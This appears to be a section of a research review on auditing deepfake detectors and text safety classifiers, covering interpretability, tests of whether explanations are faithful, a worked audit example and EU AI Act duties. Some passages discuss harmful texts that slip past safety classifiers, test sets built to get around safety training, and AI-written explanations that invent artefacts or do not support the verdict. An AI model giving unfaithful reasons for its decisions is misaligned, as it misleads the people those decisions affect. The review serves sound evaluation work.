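The EERs for separate attacks are hard to reconcile with the overall EER of 6.07%. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks, all adversarial, had EERs above 20% at every layer. At a threshold that rejects only 6.07% of genuine recordings, the detector would accept more than 20% of the fakes from each of these attacks. The overall EER can therefore be 6.07% only if the seven attacks account for less than about 30% of the fakes. An auditor should ask for error rates by attack, because the average can be low even when most fakes from some attacks get through.

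### Evidence Subspace Projection

Xiao and colleagues did compare encoders before and after fine-tuning. They wanted to know how far the difference between fake and genuine speech inside an encoder overlaps with other differences, such as silence against speech. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the short frames of each recording into classes of similar sounds.
2. For each frame, mark the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest activations as active.
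3. For a label such as "fake", record the share of sound classes in which each neuron is active more often than chance. The list for all neurons is the label's profile.
4. Subtract the "genuine" profile from the "fake" profile, and the "speech" profile from the "silence" profile.
5. Calculate how much of the fake–genuine difference lies along the silence–speech difference.

The last step is the same calculation as semantic subspace occupancy, applied to a difference between labels instead of an image's activation:

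E = ‖Qᵀr‖²

where r is the fake–genuine difference scaled to length 1, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the other difference. (The full method also rescales the profiles and, for properties with many labels, divides E by the effective number of directions.)

The table gives E, as a percentage, for silence at the beginning and end of recordings, in four versions of XLS-R.

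| Test set | Frozen | Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 | Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 14.1 | 30.0 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed | 4.9 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 0.3 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning on the 2019 data increased the overlap with silence on every test set, while fine-tuning on ASVspoof 5 changed it much less. Both versions started from the same encoder, so the fine-tuning data probably caused most of the difference. HuBERT, another speech encoder, showed a similar pattern. Silence is a known shortcut in the 2019 data. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which trimming the silence raised a detector's EER from 3.6% to 15.5%.

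Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the post-trained version by adding a training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning (*Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*). They used about 56,000 hours of genuine speech and 18,000 hours of synthetic or processed speech, including the ASVspoof datasets. Xiao and colleagues say post-training partly suppresses the silence shortcut. It does compared with the model fine-tuned on 2019 data, but on that test set the overlap is still higher than in the frozen encoder. If a developer fine-tunes such a model further, the auditor should therefore use the post-trained version as the base model, not the original XLS-R.

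A small overlap doesn't guarantee a better detector. On the 2019 test set, the version fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 15.75%, compared with 0.25% for the version fine-tuned on the 2019 data. The shortcut works on recordings that also contain it. On ASVspoof 5, the version fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 did better, with an EER of 5.69% compared with 17.98% for the other.

Xiao and colleagues call the fake–genuine difference the "decision axis", but they calculate it from the encoder's neurons without using the detector's classifier. An overlap of 30% therefore doesn't mean that silence accounts for 30% of any decision. An auditor would have to change the silence in a recording and see whether the score changes to find out whether the classifier uses it.

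Their conclusions also oversimplify some of their results. They say that fine-tuning reduces the overlap between the fake–genuine difference and differences among kinds of fake, but for the programs that generate the waveform, the overlap in XLS-R on the 2019 test set rose from 4.6% to 5.9% after fine-tuning on the 2019 data.

### Removing cues from trained detectors

Staněk and colleagues used interventions to test such cues in fine-tuned detectors. They fine-tuned WavLM Base+ with each of three back-ends on ASVspoof 5. Three researchers listened to 100 recordings and described the moments that contributed most to each score. AASIST seemed to rely mainly on silence and background noise, CA-MHFA on short speech sounds, and SLS on word endings and missing frequencies.

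To check this, they replaced most of the encoder's output during silence with an average taken from genuine silence. This shifted nearly all of AASIST's scores towards "genuine", so at the original threshold it accepted 99.99% of fakes instead of 4.06%. But its EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, which means it could still separate fakes from genuine recordings almost as well using other evidence. The replacement hardly affected CA-MHFA, which accepted 5.50% of fakes instead of 5.26%.

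The three detectors started from the same base model, but an explanation of one doesn't automatically apply to another. Each had its own fine-tuned encoder and its own back-end, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them differ. It also had no frozen version for comparison.

In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) asked whether acoustic measures designed by people add anything to a frozen WavLM-Large. The detector calculates 152 such measures, including jitter and the energy in different frequency bands. From these it computes six queries, which set the weight of each of 13 WavLM layers. The classifier receives this weighted combination and a plain average of the layers.

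Won set the weighted combination to zero in the trained detector. The EER fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech but rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of a genuine voice to the system. Won concludes that the handcrafted measures help against replays but slightly harm the detection of synthetic speech.

However, the part that Won removed consists of WavLM features, and the handcrafted measures only set their weights. Removing it therefore also takes away a second use of the encoder's output. Giving the detector the handcrafted measures from a different recording would isolate their effect better. The confidence intervals exclude zero for both changes, but they account only for the choice of test recordings, not for variation between training runs, because Won trained with a single random seed.

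In Won's other experiment, the heat map of layer weights barely changed when Won resampled the recordings (the correlation between maps was 0.99). If the map explains the decision, removing a heavily weighted layer should do more damage than removing a lightly weighted one. This was broadly true for replays (the correlation between weight and damage was 0.62) but not for synthetic speech (−0.28, not clearly different from zero). Auditors should therefore test even a stable map by intervention before treating it as an explanation.

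### A formal analysis of text classifiers

Testers of text safety classifiers usually look for harmful messages that the classifiers miss, but can try only a limited number. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove properties of whole regions of a classifier's internal space. They fully fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

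Each classifier turns a message into a final activation h and calculates

score = σ(w·h + b)

where σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around their activations, after rotating the axes to fit the data. If entry i of h ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ inside the box, the lowest value before σ is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

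Since σ always increases, σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. If it is above the threshold, that is an exact proof that the classifier flags every activation in the box.

None of the boxes passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. But a box can fail because of a corner that contains none of the texts it was drawn around. Suppose w is (2, −1), b is 0, and three toxic texts have the activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4). Their values before σ are 2, 3 and 2, so all three score at least 0.88. The box around them also contains (1, 4), which has a value of −2 and scores 0.12. There may be no text that produces this activation, and the method can't turn an activation back into text.

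Kezins and colleagues therefore looked at the original texts and found real errors, with some texts scoring between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. These errors make the proof unnecessary for the single large box, because a box around all the texts must contain the ones the classifier missed. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have been enough to find them.

A box that passed would still give a limited guarantee. It would cover any message whose activation falls inside it, but the auditor would have to run each message through the model to know whether it is covered. When Kezins and colleagues built the single Llama box from 9,900 texts and tested it on 100 others, only 23% of their activations fell inside. Types of harm missing from the original texts might fall outside entirely.

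They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The balanced threshold is a compromise between missed toxic texts and false alarms, and the cautious one catches every toxic text in a small test set. Precision is the share of flagged texts in that set that were toxic.

| Classifier | Area under the ROC curve | Certified share, balanced threshold | Precision | Certified share, cautious threshold | Precision |
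|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.6 | 55% | 93% | 100% | 63% |
| GPT-2 | 82.3 | 90% | 77% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 80% | 97% | 80% | 97% |

The certified share is a poor measure of classifier quality. GPT-2 is the worst at separating toxic from harmless texts but has the highest share at the balanced threshold. A classifier that flagged everything would get 100%, because the calculation ignores harmless texts. BERT's 100% applies only to the fitted distribution, and some of the actual texts score below its cautious threshold of 0.13.

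The proof covers only the last step of each classifier. It doesn't show whether a missed text was already hard to recognise from the base model's activations or became so during fine-tuning.

### Probes on ordinary chat models

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) come closer to that question because they detect harmful requests from the activations of chat models without changing their weights. For each layer, they find the direction that best separates harmful from safe requests. They then measure how far a new request lies along each direction, summarise the values from all layers in seven numbers, and pass these to a classifier with 288 weights.

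They compared this method with four dedicated safety classifiers on eight test sets, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of harmful requests found. The method averaged between 84.7 and 89.3, depending on the chat model, and the dedicated classifiers averaged between 71.4 and 87.8. A detector that uses an ordinary chat model's activations can therefore perform about as well as a dedicated classifier.

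On one test set of requests designed to get around safety training, Mohammad and Bayazıt's table shows their method beating all four classifiers only when it uses OLMo2-7B, with a score of 98.4 against 96.9 for the best classifier. With the other three chat models, the method scored between 92.1 and 95.8, although they claim that it beats the classifiers with every chat model.

The paper doesn't name the dedicated classifiers or their base models, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The chat models had also been instruction-tuned, so their activations don't show what pre-training alone provided. An auditor could run a direct test with the Llama classifier of Kezins and colleagues by training a linear probe on the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same labelled data, then comparing its errors with those of the LoRA version. Texts that only the probe gets right would be good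 candidates for errors introduced by fine-tuning.

### Speech and text compared

Speech and text models already contain a lot of information useful for detection before task-specific fine-tuning, as CLIP does for images. This is less surprising for text, where pre-training and fine-tuning probably have more similar goals.

Older papers in both fields also report that fine-tuning changes late layers most. *Wav2vec-S* (2021) reports this for wav2vec 2.0 after fine-tuning on speech recognition, and *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) cites similar results for language models. Neither paper studied detectors, so an auditor can use the pattern to decide which layers to examine first, but not to explain a detector's verdict.

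The fields differ most in whether researchers have compared models before and after fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues did so for named properties in speech encoders, while neither of the text studies above compares a safety classifier with its own base model. The speaker's gender overlapped with the fake–genuine difference by at most 1.4% in the frozen speech encoders, and by more on most test sets after fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues didn't test everything an auditor might suspect, such as the speaker's identity, so their results can't show whether speech detectors have an equivalent of semantic fallback.

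Their method could probably be adapted to text, with words in place of sound classes. An auditor could measure how much the difference between harmful and harmless messages overlaps with the difference between messages that do and don't mention a religious minority, first in the base model and then in the classifier. If the overlap grew, the auditor could then add mentions of the minority to harmless messages and check whether the classifier's scores rise more than those of a probe on the base model.

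## Explaining a decision and writing the audit report

When a detector flags someone's video, voice or message, the organisation using it can at least tell that person the score, the threshold, and how often the detector flags genuine material of the same kind. This false-positive rate matters most, because a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the material is fake.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) corrected a face-swap detector's scores to match the real frequency of fakes on familiar material. It then applied the same correction to fakes from 21 generators. The corrected scores were off by 1 to 7 percentage points on average for face swaps, but by 51 points for images from PixArt, which the detector couldn't tell from real ones. Refitting the correction on labelled examples from each generator reduced the error to 6 points or less. But this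 requires knowing the generator, and nobody knows which one, if any, produced a disputed clip, so a notice that gives a probability will often be wrong.

Explaining a detector's decision is harder than reporting its error rates. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. To test whether a reason is faithful, an auditor changes only the evidence it cites and runs the detector again. If the reason is faithful, the score should change more than it does after an equally large edit elsewhere. Auditors of deepfake detectors need this comparison because almost any edit can affect the score. For example, digitally smoothing away make-up turns a genuine clip into a manipulated one.

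### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that seem to matter most to the verdict. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, weights a layer's activations by how strongly the output responds to them. In the usual deletion test, researchers hide patches in order of importance and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) applies this test to breast scans. Biswas found it misleading for deepfake detectors, because a good detector scores a fake so close to 1 that differences barely show.

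Biswas instead divided each image into 64 patches, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest changed the score most when removed. Across 20 generators, this agreement rose with the detector's ability to recognise the fakes (correlation 0.94). On fakes that the detector couldn't recognise, the map was unrelated to the effect of removing patches. Heat maps are therefore least trustworthy on unfamiliar fakes, where people most need an explanation. The detectors were convolutional networks, so the figures may not apply to CLIP. However, an auditor can repeat the test on a single disputed frame with 65 runs of the detector.

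Even a faithful heat map describes the model, not the forgery. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained small networks on top of six frozen vision models to predict how authentic people find an image (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*). Several predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the best score that the noise in people's ratings allows, but heat maps from different models generally agreed only weakly. This task isn't forgery detection, but *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) gives a similar example with two detectors. For the same image, the pre-trained detector's map covered much of the upper face, while the map from a network trained from scratch was concentrated near the eyes.

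A notice can therefore state that the detector responded to the cheeks, but not that someone altered them. The map also does not show whether the detector responded to make-up, lighting or the smoothing that a face swap leaves.

### Named features and similar examples

A latent labelled "heavy make-up" offers a more specific reason. An auditor can test it inside the network, by subtracting the latent's contribution, and outside it, by filming the same person without make-up. If subtracting the contribution lowers the score and removing the make-up doesn't, the latent affects the verdict but its label is probably wrong.

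Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false positives from their crosscoder because they consider missing a feature in a safety audit worse than raising a false alarm. In a notice to one person, avoiding false alarms should take priority. An auditor can search broadly for candidate features, but should tell the person only about those that passed both tests on the clip being explained.

A layperson can easily understand an explanation that shows similar training examples and says "The detector treated your clip like these." But similarity inside the encoder may have little to do with manipulation. CLIP groups faces by identity even after fine-tuning, so the nearest examples might just be other frames of someone who looks like the newsreader. To test whether the cited examples mattered, the developer has to retrain without them and compare the result with runs that leave out the same number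 of random examples. Removing a single frame out of 22,352 will rarely change a verdict. The test takes much less computation for a system that retrieves labelled images while it runs, because the auditor can delete the cited images from the collection and submit the clip again. Training images also show other people, who may not have agreed to appear in someone else's notice.

### Reasons that the detector writes itself

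*Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models may describe plausible artefacts that have no basis in the image, and *Beyond Generation* (2026) mentions a model that reported a distortion that wasn't there. Training can also improve a model's explanations without improving its verdicts. In *Omni-Fake* (2026), removing the training rewards for good explanations made the explanations much worse, while detection stayed almost the same.

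In *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*, Filippov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) use a detector to classify each image as real or fake. The result determines which of two language models then writes an explanation from the image, one fine-tuned to explain fakes and the other to explain real images. If the detector flags a genuine photograph as fake, the model for fakes will probably describe signs of manipulation anyway, because it was trained only on explanations of fakes. The detector was right on 93.5% of 200,000 test images, so the wrong model explained about 13,000 of them.

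The challenge scored explanations on their similarity to reference texts, their simplicity, and whether they mentioned the right objects and visible evidence. An explanation can score well on all of these without describing what the detector used. The detector also produces a map of suspicious patches from the same internal features that contribute to its verdict, so the map would be a better starting point for a faithfulness test than the text.

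#### YuFeng-XGuard

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, describe a text safety classifier that Alibaba built from its Qwen3 language models. Its first output is a single token for the category of risk, and the probability of this token serves as the confidence score. An explanation follows only if the user wants one. The probability of the whole output is

P(category, reason | message) = P(category | message) × P(reason | category, message)

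The first factor doesn't include the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the category. Training might still connect the two, since the same weights produce both. Lin and colleagues suggest that learning to justify its categories leads the model to choose categories it can justify. Training a second model on the same labels without explanations would test this. Larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations in the training data, so YuFeng-XGuard learned to give the kind of reasons those models would give.

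Lin and colleagues also tried having the model explain before classifying. After ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the F1 score in all eight groups of tests, for example from 76.3 to 74.2 on multilingual prompts. After reinforcement learning, explaining first did better on those prompts, with 79.3 against 76.5. They released the version without reinforcement learning, which classifies first. When a model explains first, the explanation can influence the verdict but may still leave out the real cause.

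One of their examples shows how an auditor could test a written reason. A shop's policy bans wildlife and hunting tools, among other goods. A user requested three marketing points for a mousetrap, with emphasis on its ability to catch weasels. The classifier assigned the request to the banned category with a confidence of 0.67, and the explanation cited unregulated selling and possible breaches of wildlife law. To test the wildlife reason, the auditor can change "weasels" to "mice" and run the classifier again. If the confidence stays near 0.67, that reason is not faithful. As a comparison, the auditor can ask for four marketing points instead of three, which shouldn't affect the confidence. The auditor should test the claim about unregulated selling separately.

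#### LR-GUARD

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which adds two LoRA adapters to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LR-GUARD learned from a teacher classifier that writes out the case for a message being safe, the case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It replaces this text with 32 special tokens, whose activations are meant to carry the same reasoning. The first adapter uses these tokens to reach a verdict. If someone asks for the reasoning, the second adapter writes it out afterwards, and this text never affects the verdict.

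Islam and colleagues measured how well the reconstructed text matches the teacher's. The average semantic similarity was between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. One annotator also compared 100 examples and judged that all three parts kept the teacher's meaning in 72 of them. In 85, the reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict. In the other 15, a person asking why a message was blocked could have received reasoning that didn't support the decision.

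These results measure agreement with the teacher. LR-GUARD could score highly even if it had reached its verdict in a completely different way. The second adapter can also read the original message, so it might imitate the teacher's reasoning well without using the 32 tokens.

In a separate experiment, Islam and colleagues replaced the activations at the special tokens with those from another message that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. Confidence in the correct label rose on average when both messages had the same label and generally fell when their labels differed. This is causal evidence that the tokens influence the verdict. But the activations may carry only the answer "safe" or "unsafe" rather than the reasoning behind it, and the experiment replaced all three parts at once, so it does not separate their effects.

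Researchers could link the text to the verdict by reconstructing the reasoning after such a replacement. If the verdict changed but the text still supported the old one, the text would not faithfully explain the verdict. LR-GUARD also quotes the words it labels as unsafe, which are easier to test. If a classifier flagged "How can I not bomb the test at school?" and quoted "bomb", an auditor could replace the word with "fail" and see whether the flag disappears.

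### The order of an audit

It is safer for an auditor to start with the system's errors and then use the internal comparison to explain them. An auditor who starts by looking for interesting features will probably find some, whether or not they matter.

1. **Record the system.** Note the exact base model, the fine-tuning data, which weights the developer trained, the learning rate, the random seeds and the threshold. Include the face cropping and the averaging over frames.
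2. **Test across domains.** Use material from sources absent from the fine-tuning set, and report errors on genuine and fake clips separately.
3. **Run the comparisons.** Test the frozen encoder with a linear probe, and a control fine-tune, on the same clips.
4. **Form a hypothesis.** Compare the detector's weights or activations with those of its base model, and write down what should happen if the suspected cue is responsible.
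5. **Intervene.** Remove the cue from the input or the activations, and make a comparable change that should have no effect.
6. **Repeat after every update** to the base model or the fine-tuned module.

An auditor with access only through a company's server can do the second step and the input half of the fifth, but needs the company's help for the rest.

### A worked example with studio make-up

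The figures in this example are invented. A broadcaster uses a detector built from CLIP, with the layer normalisations and classifier trained on FaceForensics++. The detector gives a genuine clip of a newsreader a score of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5. The auditor suspects that the detector treats heavy make-up as a sign of a face swap.

To test this without editing any video, the auditor films 200 presenters twice in the same studio, once with heavy make-up and once without. The control encoder is the head-turn model described earlier. The auditor freezes it and adds a linear classifier to distinguish real faces from fake ones, as with the original CLIP. The auditor sets each model's threshold so that it catches 90% of fakes in a separate set.

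| Model | Flagged without make-up | Flagged with make-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 8 (4%) | 38 (19%) | 15 points |
| Frozen CLIP with linear classifier | 18 (9%) | 28 (14%) | 5 points |
| Control encoder with linear classifier | 16 (8%) | 26 (13%) | 5 points |

Four more training runs of each model give differences of 13 to 17 points for the detector and 3 to 7 for the other two models. Adapting the encoder to real and fake labels therefore added about 10 points. The other 5 points don't measure pre-training alone.

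Next, the auditor decomposes the weight change and finds a direction that responds to matt, even skin. On the clips with make-up, the average activation along this direction is 1.0 in CLIP, 1.1 in the control and 1.8 in the detector. CLIP already had this feature, and fine-tuning made it stronger. The auditor predicts that removing the direction will reduce false alarms on made-up faces and hardly affect other faces.

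After the removal, the detector flags 16 of the clips with make-up instead of 38, and still flags 8 of those without. It catches 88% of fakes instead of 90%. Removing other directions that make up a similar share of the activations leaves the number of flagged make-up clips between 36 and 39. These results support the hypothesis. If the number of flagged make-up clips had stayed at 38, the auditor would have had to abandon the hypothesis, even though fine-tuning had clearly strengthened the feature.

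The score for the newsreader's own clip drops from 0.8 to 0.3, so make-up is a reasonable explanation for that flag. The clips of 16 presenters remain above the threshold, so make-up isn't a reasonable explanation for their flags, and the auditor has to test each disputed clip separately.

The error rates also show how little a flag proves. Suppose that 1 in 100 clips of presenters in heavy make-up is fake and that the detector catches 90% of these fakes. Out of 10,000 clips, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,881, so fewer than 5% of flagged clips would be fake. The broadcaster could write to the newsreader:

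> The detector gave your clip a score of 0.8, above its threshold of 0.5. It flags about one in five genuine clips of presenters in heavy make-up. When we removed its response to even skin, the clip's score fell to 0.3. The original score is weak evidence that anyone altered the clip, and a person will review the clip.

The developer then adds genuine faces with make-up to the fine-tuning data and retrains. The auditor can reuse the filmed pairs if the developer didn't train on them, but has to search for the direction again because retraining may have changed it. Changing the base model makes the old direction meaningless. The auditor also has to repeat the whole cross-domain test, since retraining may have replaced one shortcut with another.

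### Wording for the report

Each of the following statements needs different evidence. The last column continues the invented example.

| Wording | Evidence required | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up **can be read from the activations** | A linear probe predicts it for people outside the probe's training set, much better than a probe trained on random labels | A probe on CLIP is right 93% of the time, against 51% with random labels |
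| The response to make-up **changed during fine-tuning** | A difference between the detector and its exact base model, on the same new clips and at the same layer | Average activation of 1.8 in the detector and 1.0 in CLIP |
| The change is **absent from the control** | The same measurement in several control fine-tunes with the same frames and recipe but unrelated labels | Average activation of 1.1 in the control |
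| Make-up **changes the verdict when removed** | Removal in the finished detector at its original threshold, compared with removing other directions of similar size | 16 clips flagged instead of 38 |

An auditor shouldn't assume that establishing one of these statements also establishes the ones before it. In a detector with a frozen encoder, for example, removing make-up can change the verdict even though fine-tuning didn't change how the encoder represents make-up. The auditor needs the last three kinds of evidence together to write that learning from "real" and "fake" labels strengthened the response to make-up and that this led to false alarms.

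If the report says "absent", it should also give the smallest change that the control runs could have detected, because a few runs can't rule out a very small change. If the auditor had no access to the activations, the report can at most describe how the detector's output changed with the input, for example "The detector flagged fewer presenters when we filmed them without make-up."

### Legal duties in the European Union

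Annex III of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence when they investigate or prosecute crimes. A deepfake detector that police run on a video exhibit would normally be high-risk. A detector that a platform uses to label uploads isn't high-risk merely because it looks for deepfakes.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, with instructions that cover its accuracy and known limits. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that is based on such a system and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national law can restrict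 this right, which matters especially in police work. The Act doesn't prescribe heat maps or any other explanation technique.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. According to an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk, so anyone who wants to rely on the article before those dates should get legal advice.

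The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines on them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. The duties are mainly to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. They don't entitle anyone to the reasons for a detector's verdict.

A developer who fine-tunes a foundation model may also take on the duties of a model provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, full fine-tuning would have to cover roughly 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, far more than a text safety classifier needs. CLIP's image encoder probably isn't a general-purpose model under these guidelines,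 because their criteria are for models that generate text, speech, images or video. But a company that sells a detector for police use is still the provider of that system, however little fine-tuning it did, and has to meet the duties in Article 13.
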